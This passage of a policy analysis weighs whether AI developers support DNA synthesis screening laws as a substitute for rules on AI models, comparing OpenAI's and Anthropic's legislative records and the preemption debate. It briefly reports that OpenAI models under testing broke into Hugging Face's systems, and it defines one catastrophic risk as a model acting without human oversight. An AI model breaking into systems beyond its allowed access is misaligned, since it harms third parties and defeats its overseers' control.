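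Another criticism is that large developers want rules that hurt smaller rivals. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argues that a well-resourced developer already does everything OpenAI wants the law to require, while a smaller one would need a new department to comply. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune (2026) that competitors might struggle to afford the stricter safeguards OpenAI proposed in August.

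This second criticism doesn't apply to the letter, because a screening law would impose no costs on rival AI developers. It also puts the companies in a difficult position, because critics suspect them of burdening competitors when they ask for rules on themselves and of avoiding regulation when they ask for rules on others. Either suspicion may be right in a particular case, but what a company did about specific bills is better evidence of its motives than a general theory.

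### OpenAI and Anthropic on model rules

The table compares the two companies' positions on the main proposals to regulate AI models.

| Date | Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | California's SB 1047: safety tests before release | Opposed | Cautious support |
| 2025 | California's SB 53: published safety plans and incident reports | No support until the governor had signed it | Endorsed |
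| By September 2026 | Safety bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts | Supported, and wants states to adopt similar rules | Supported, and wants states to adopt ever stricter rules |
| September 2026 | California's SB 813 and AB 1405, on AI auditors | Endorsed | Not established |
| October 2026 | Power for California's courts to suspend a dangerous model | Did not propose it | Proposed it |

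OpenAI's early record partly supports the sceptics. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. According to a summary in Longterm Wiki, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, complained that OpenAI had criticised no specific provision and had argued only that Congress should act instead. OpenAI (2025) then urged Newsom to avoid state rules that duplicated or conflicted with those of other democratic governments. In April 2026 it backed an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer warned legislators about a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*.

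In these arguments, OpenAI objected to who was making the rules and to the risk that the rules would conflict. It did not use DNA screening in any of them. Its June 2025 biology post mentioned physical barriers to misuse, but not as a reason to leave models unregulated.

OpenAI was already asking for stricter rules on itself when it endorsed a screening mandate. On 21 August 2026, it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. In July, models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and SB 53 had not required OpenAI to disclose the break-in. In a post on 9 September, Lehane asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports. He also endorsed the screening bill AB 1864 and said the federal rules would have to add to the state bills.

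Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed OpenAI's August request, but found it "a little funny" that the company now said it had supported SB 53, given how it had behaved at the time. Even so, OpenAI's position has changed. It asked for both screening and model rules on the same day, which it would have had no reason to do if it wanted screening instead of rules.

OpenAI's support for SB 813 and AB 1405 commits it to very little, because the bills regulate who may audit AI systems and how independent the auditors must be, but don't require any developer to have an audit. A developer that chooses an audit may reduce its legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, still opposed both bills because it feared separate Californian standards,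 according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI's request to Congress is better evidence that it supports rules on AI models, because compulsory assessments would bind OpenAI.

Anthropic's record is harder to reconcile with the suspicion that developers support screening instead of rules on AI models. In 2023 Amodei asked the Senate for mandatory safety tests on AI models and did not mention DNA screening. The company gave SB 1047 cautious support in August 2024 (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024) and endorsed SB 53 the following year. It was the only leading developer to back SB 53, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic pushes states to compete on ever-tougher AI safety rules* (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

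A week after Amodei signed the June letter, Anthropic published a framework for federal legislation. It would require companies like Anthropic to test their models, submit to independent evaluation, maintain security programmes and publish regular risk reports, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

Anthropic made a similar proposal to Newsom in October. Independent evaluators would report the risks they found to California's attorney general, who could ask a court to suspend the use or further development of a company's models after concluding that they posed an "imminent risk of catastrophic harm". Developers would pay into a state-run fund for evaluators instead of hiring their own (Infobae, *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA*, 2026). That would make it harder for a company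 to choose a lenient auditor. A week earlier, OpenAI had written to Newsom in favour of shutdown controls and independent auditors, but it did not propose letting a government block a model.

Anthropic has endorsed several state bills on AI but is not known to have endorsed a screening bill. It has therefore done more for rules on AI models than for screening, the opposite of what would be expected if it supported screening as a substitute for those rules.

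Both companies support state laws, but *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state proposals failed and that the ones that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did. A company therefore gives up less by endorsing such a law than its announcement may suggest, though the law does stop it from quietly dropping the practice later.

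### Google, Microsoft and Meta

In March 2025, Google complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to AI's risks. By July 2026, Google DeepMind, like OpenAI, was asking for AI rules and screening together. The same post called for a federal safety framework for the most advanced AI and backed S. 3741, the Cotton-Klobuchar screening bill. Its request for a framework was more general than its support for screening, since it didn't name a bill.

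Rules on the most advanced AI models would miss the free design tools that worry Microsoft, which supports its call for other points of control. A sceptic could still read that call as an attempt to direct attention away from the most advanced models. It is unclear whether Microsoft supported or opposed particular bills on AI models in the same period.

Meta has come closest to arguing for screening instead of rules on AI models. In its 2024 comments, it opposed new binding law on AI for the time being and, using phishing as an example, argued for protecting potential victims instead of restricting models. Meta did not extend this reasoning to biology, where it would become the argument sceptics fear, that DNA screening should replace rules on models. It also wrote the comments two years before its chief AI officer signed the letter.

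Meta later became more accepting of at least one law, SB 53. In a letter opposing federal limits on state AI rules, Democratic congresswoman Matsui (2025) of California wrote that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies that agreed the law was a step in the right direction.

A legislator, too, can sincerely want DNA companies to screen orders and still think a particular AI bill is a mistake. Representative Anna Eshoo, for example, introduced the House version of the Securing Gene Synthesis Act in 2023 and opposed SB 1047 a year later because of its possible effect on California's economy.

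### Should federal law override state AI laws?

Congress can pass a law that overrides, or preempts, state laws on the same subject. For AI developers, preemption may matter as much as what the federal rules require. It can increase or reduce regulation, depending on whether the federal law is stricter or weaker than the state laws it replaces.

Attempts to override state AI laws without a strong replacement have gone badly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would have barred states from adding new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan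 announced a revision that would preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described them.

OpenAI wants states to pass matching laws that Congress can later turn into a national standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". Lehane wrote in September that states should keep acting until Congress does. He did not make clear whether they could keep stricter rules afterwards. OpenAI has also argued that federal experts should handle highly technical reviews and national security questions. Its approach to AI resembles the June letter's approach to DNA, since the signatories also wanted a federal law first and consistent state laws in the meantime.

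OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has personally funded Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against state AI rules. His donations are evidence of his own views, not a company position, just as Altman's signature on the June letter was not an endorsement by OpenAI. But legislators who hear from both OpenAI and the group may reasonably be unsure which to believe.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic opposes overriding state AI laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. It also wants states to keep control of subjects such as child safety. Reuters noted in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) that this put the company at odds with Trump, who wanted Congress to supersede state rules.

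Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in the autumn of 2026, then raised doubts about how firm the condition was. It would have overridden some state rules, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the federal standard it offered in return was not very strong. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft preserved state laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability. He also said the company would revise the clause on state rules to match its framework better, which suggests that the critics had found a real problem. Still, the draft would have seriously restricted developers by letting the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model.

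The positions of Google, Microsoft and Meta on the 2026 proposals are not established. Trade groups have more openly favoured a single national rulebook. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the June draft with its three-year freeze, while unions and consumer groups objected to the freeze. A trade group's position doesn't show what each member wants, but a company can benefit from the group's campaign without publicly backing it.

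### A self-interested proposal can still be sound

A brewery may support roadside breath tests because it prefers them to a higher tax on beer. The tests still catch drunk drivers, so the brewery's motive is no reason to abolish them. But the tests don't prevent liver disease, so legislators should decide on the tax separately.

The same reasoning applies to DNA screening. Whether it stops a dangerous order depends on which sequences providers check, how well they check them and how many providers take part, even if OpenAI or Microsoft has a selfish reason to support the law. Gammack also has a commercial interest in the law.

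A company's interest is more useful for predicting what its proposal might leave out. An AI developer has little reason to worry about how a small DNA company will pay for reviews or whether the government can afford inspections, but it has a strong reason to avoid duties on itself. Legislators who receive a proposal from AI developers should therefore look most closely at how it handles funding and rules for AI models, neither of which the June letter covers.

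### Harms that need no synthetic DNA

Even perfect screening would not stop every biological attack. Someone with access to a stock of a dangerous pathogen can grow more of it, possibly with an AI model's help, without ordering any DNA for a provider to screen. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the letters to a microbiologist who had worked at the Army's biodefence laboratory.

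Many of the other harms that worry legislators have nothing to do with biology. The June draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It listed three ways this could happen: helping someone develop a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack, or taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight. DNA screening addresses only part of the first, because chemical and nuclear weapons don't require synthetic DNA.

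The break-in at Hugging Face happened entirely on computers, so a law on screening DNA orders could not have prevented it or required OpenAI to report it. California's SB 53 didn't require a report either. Requiring one would take a change to the rules on AI models, which OpenAI asked for in August.
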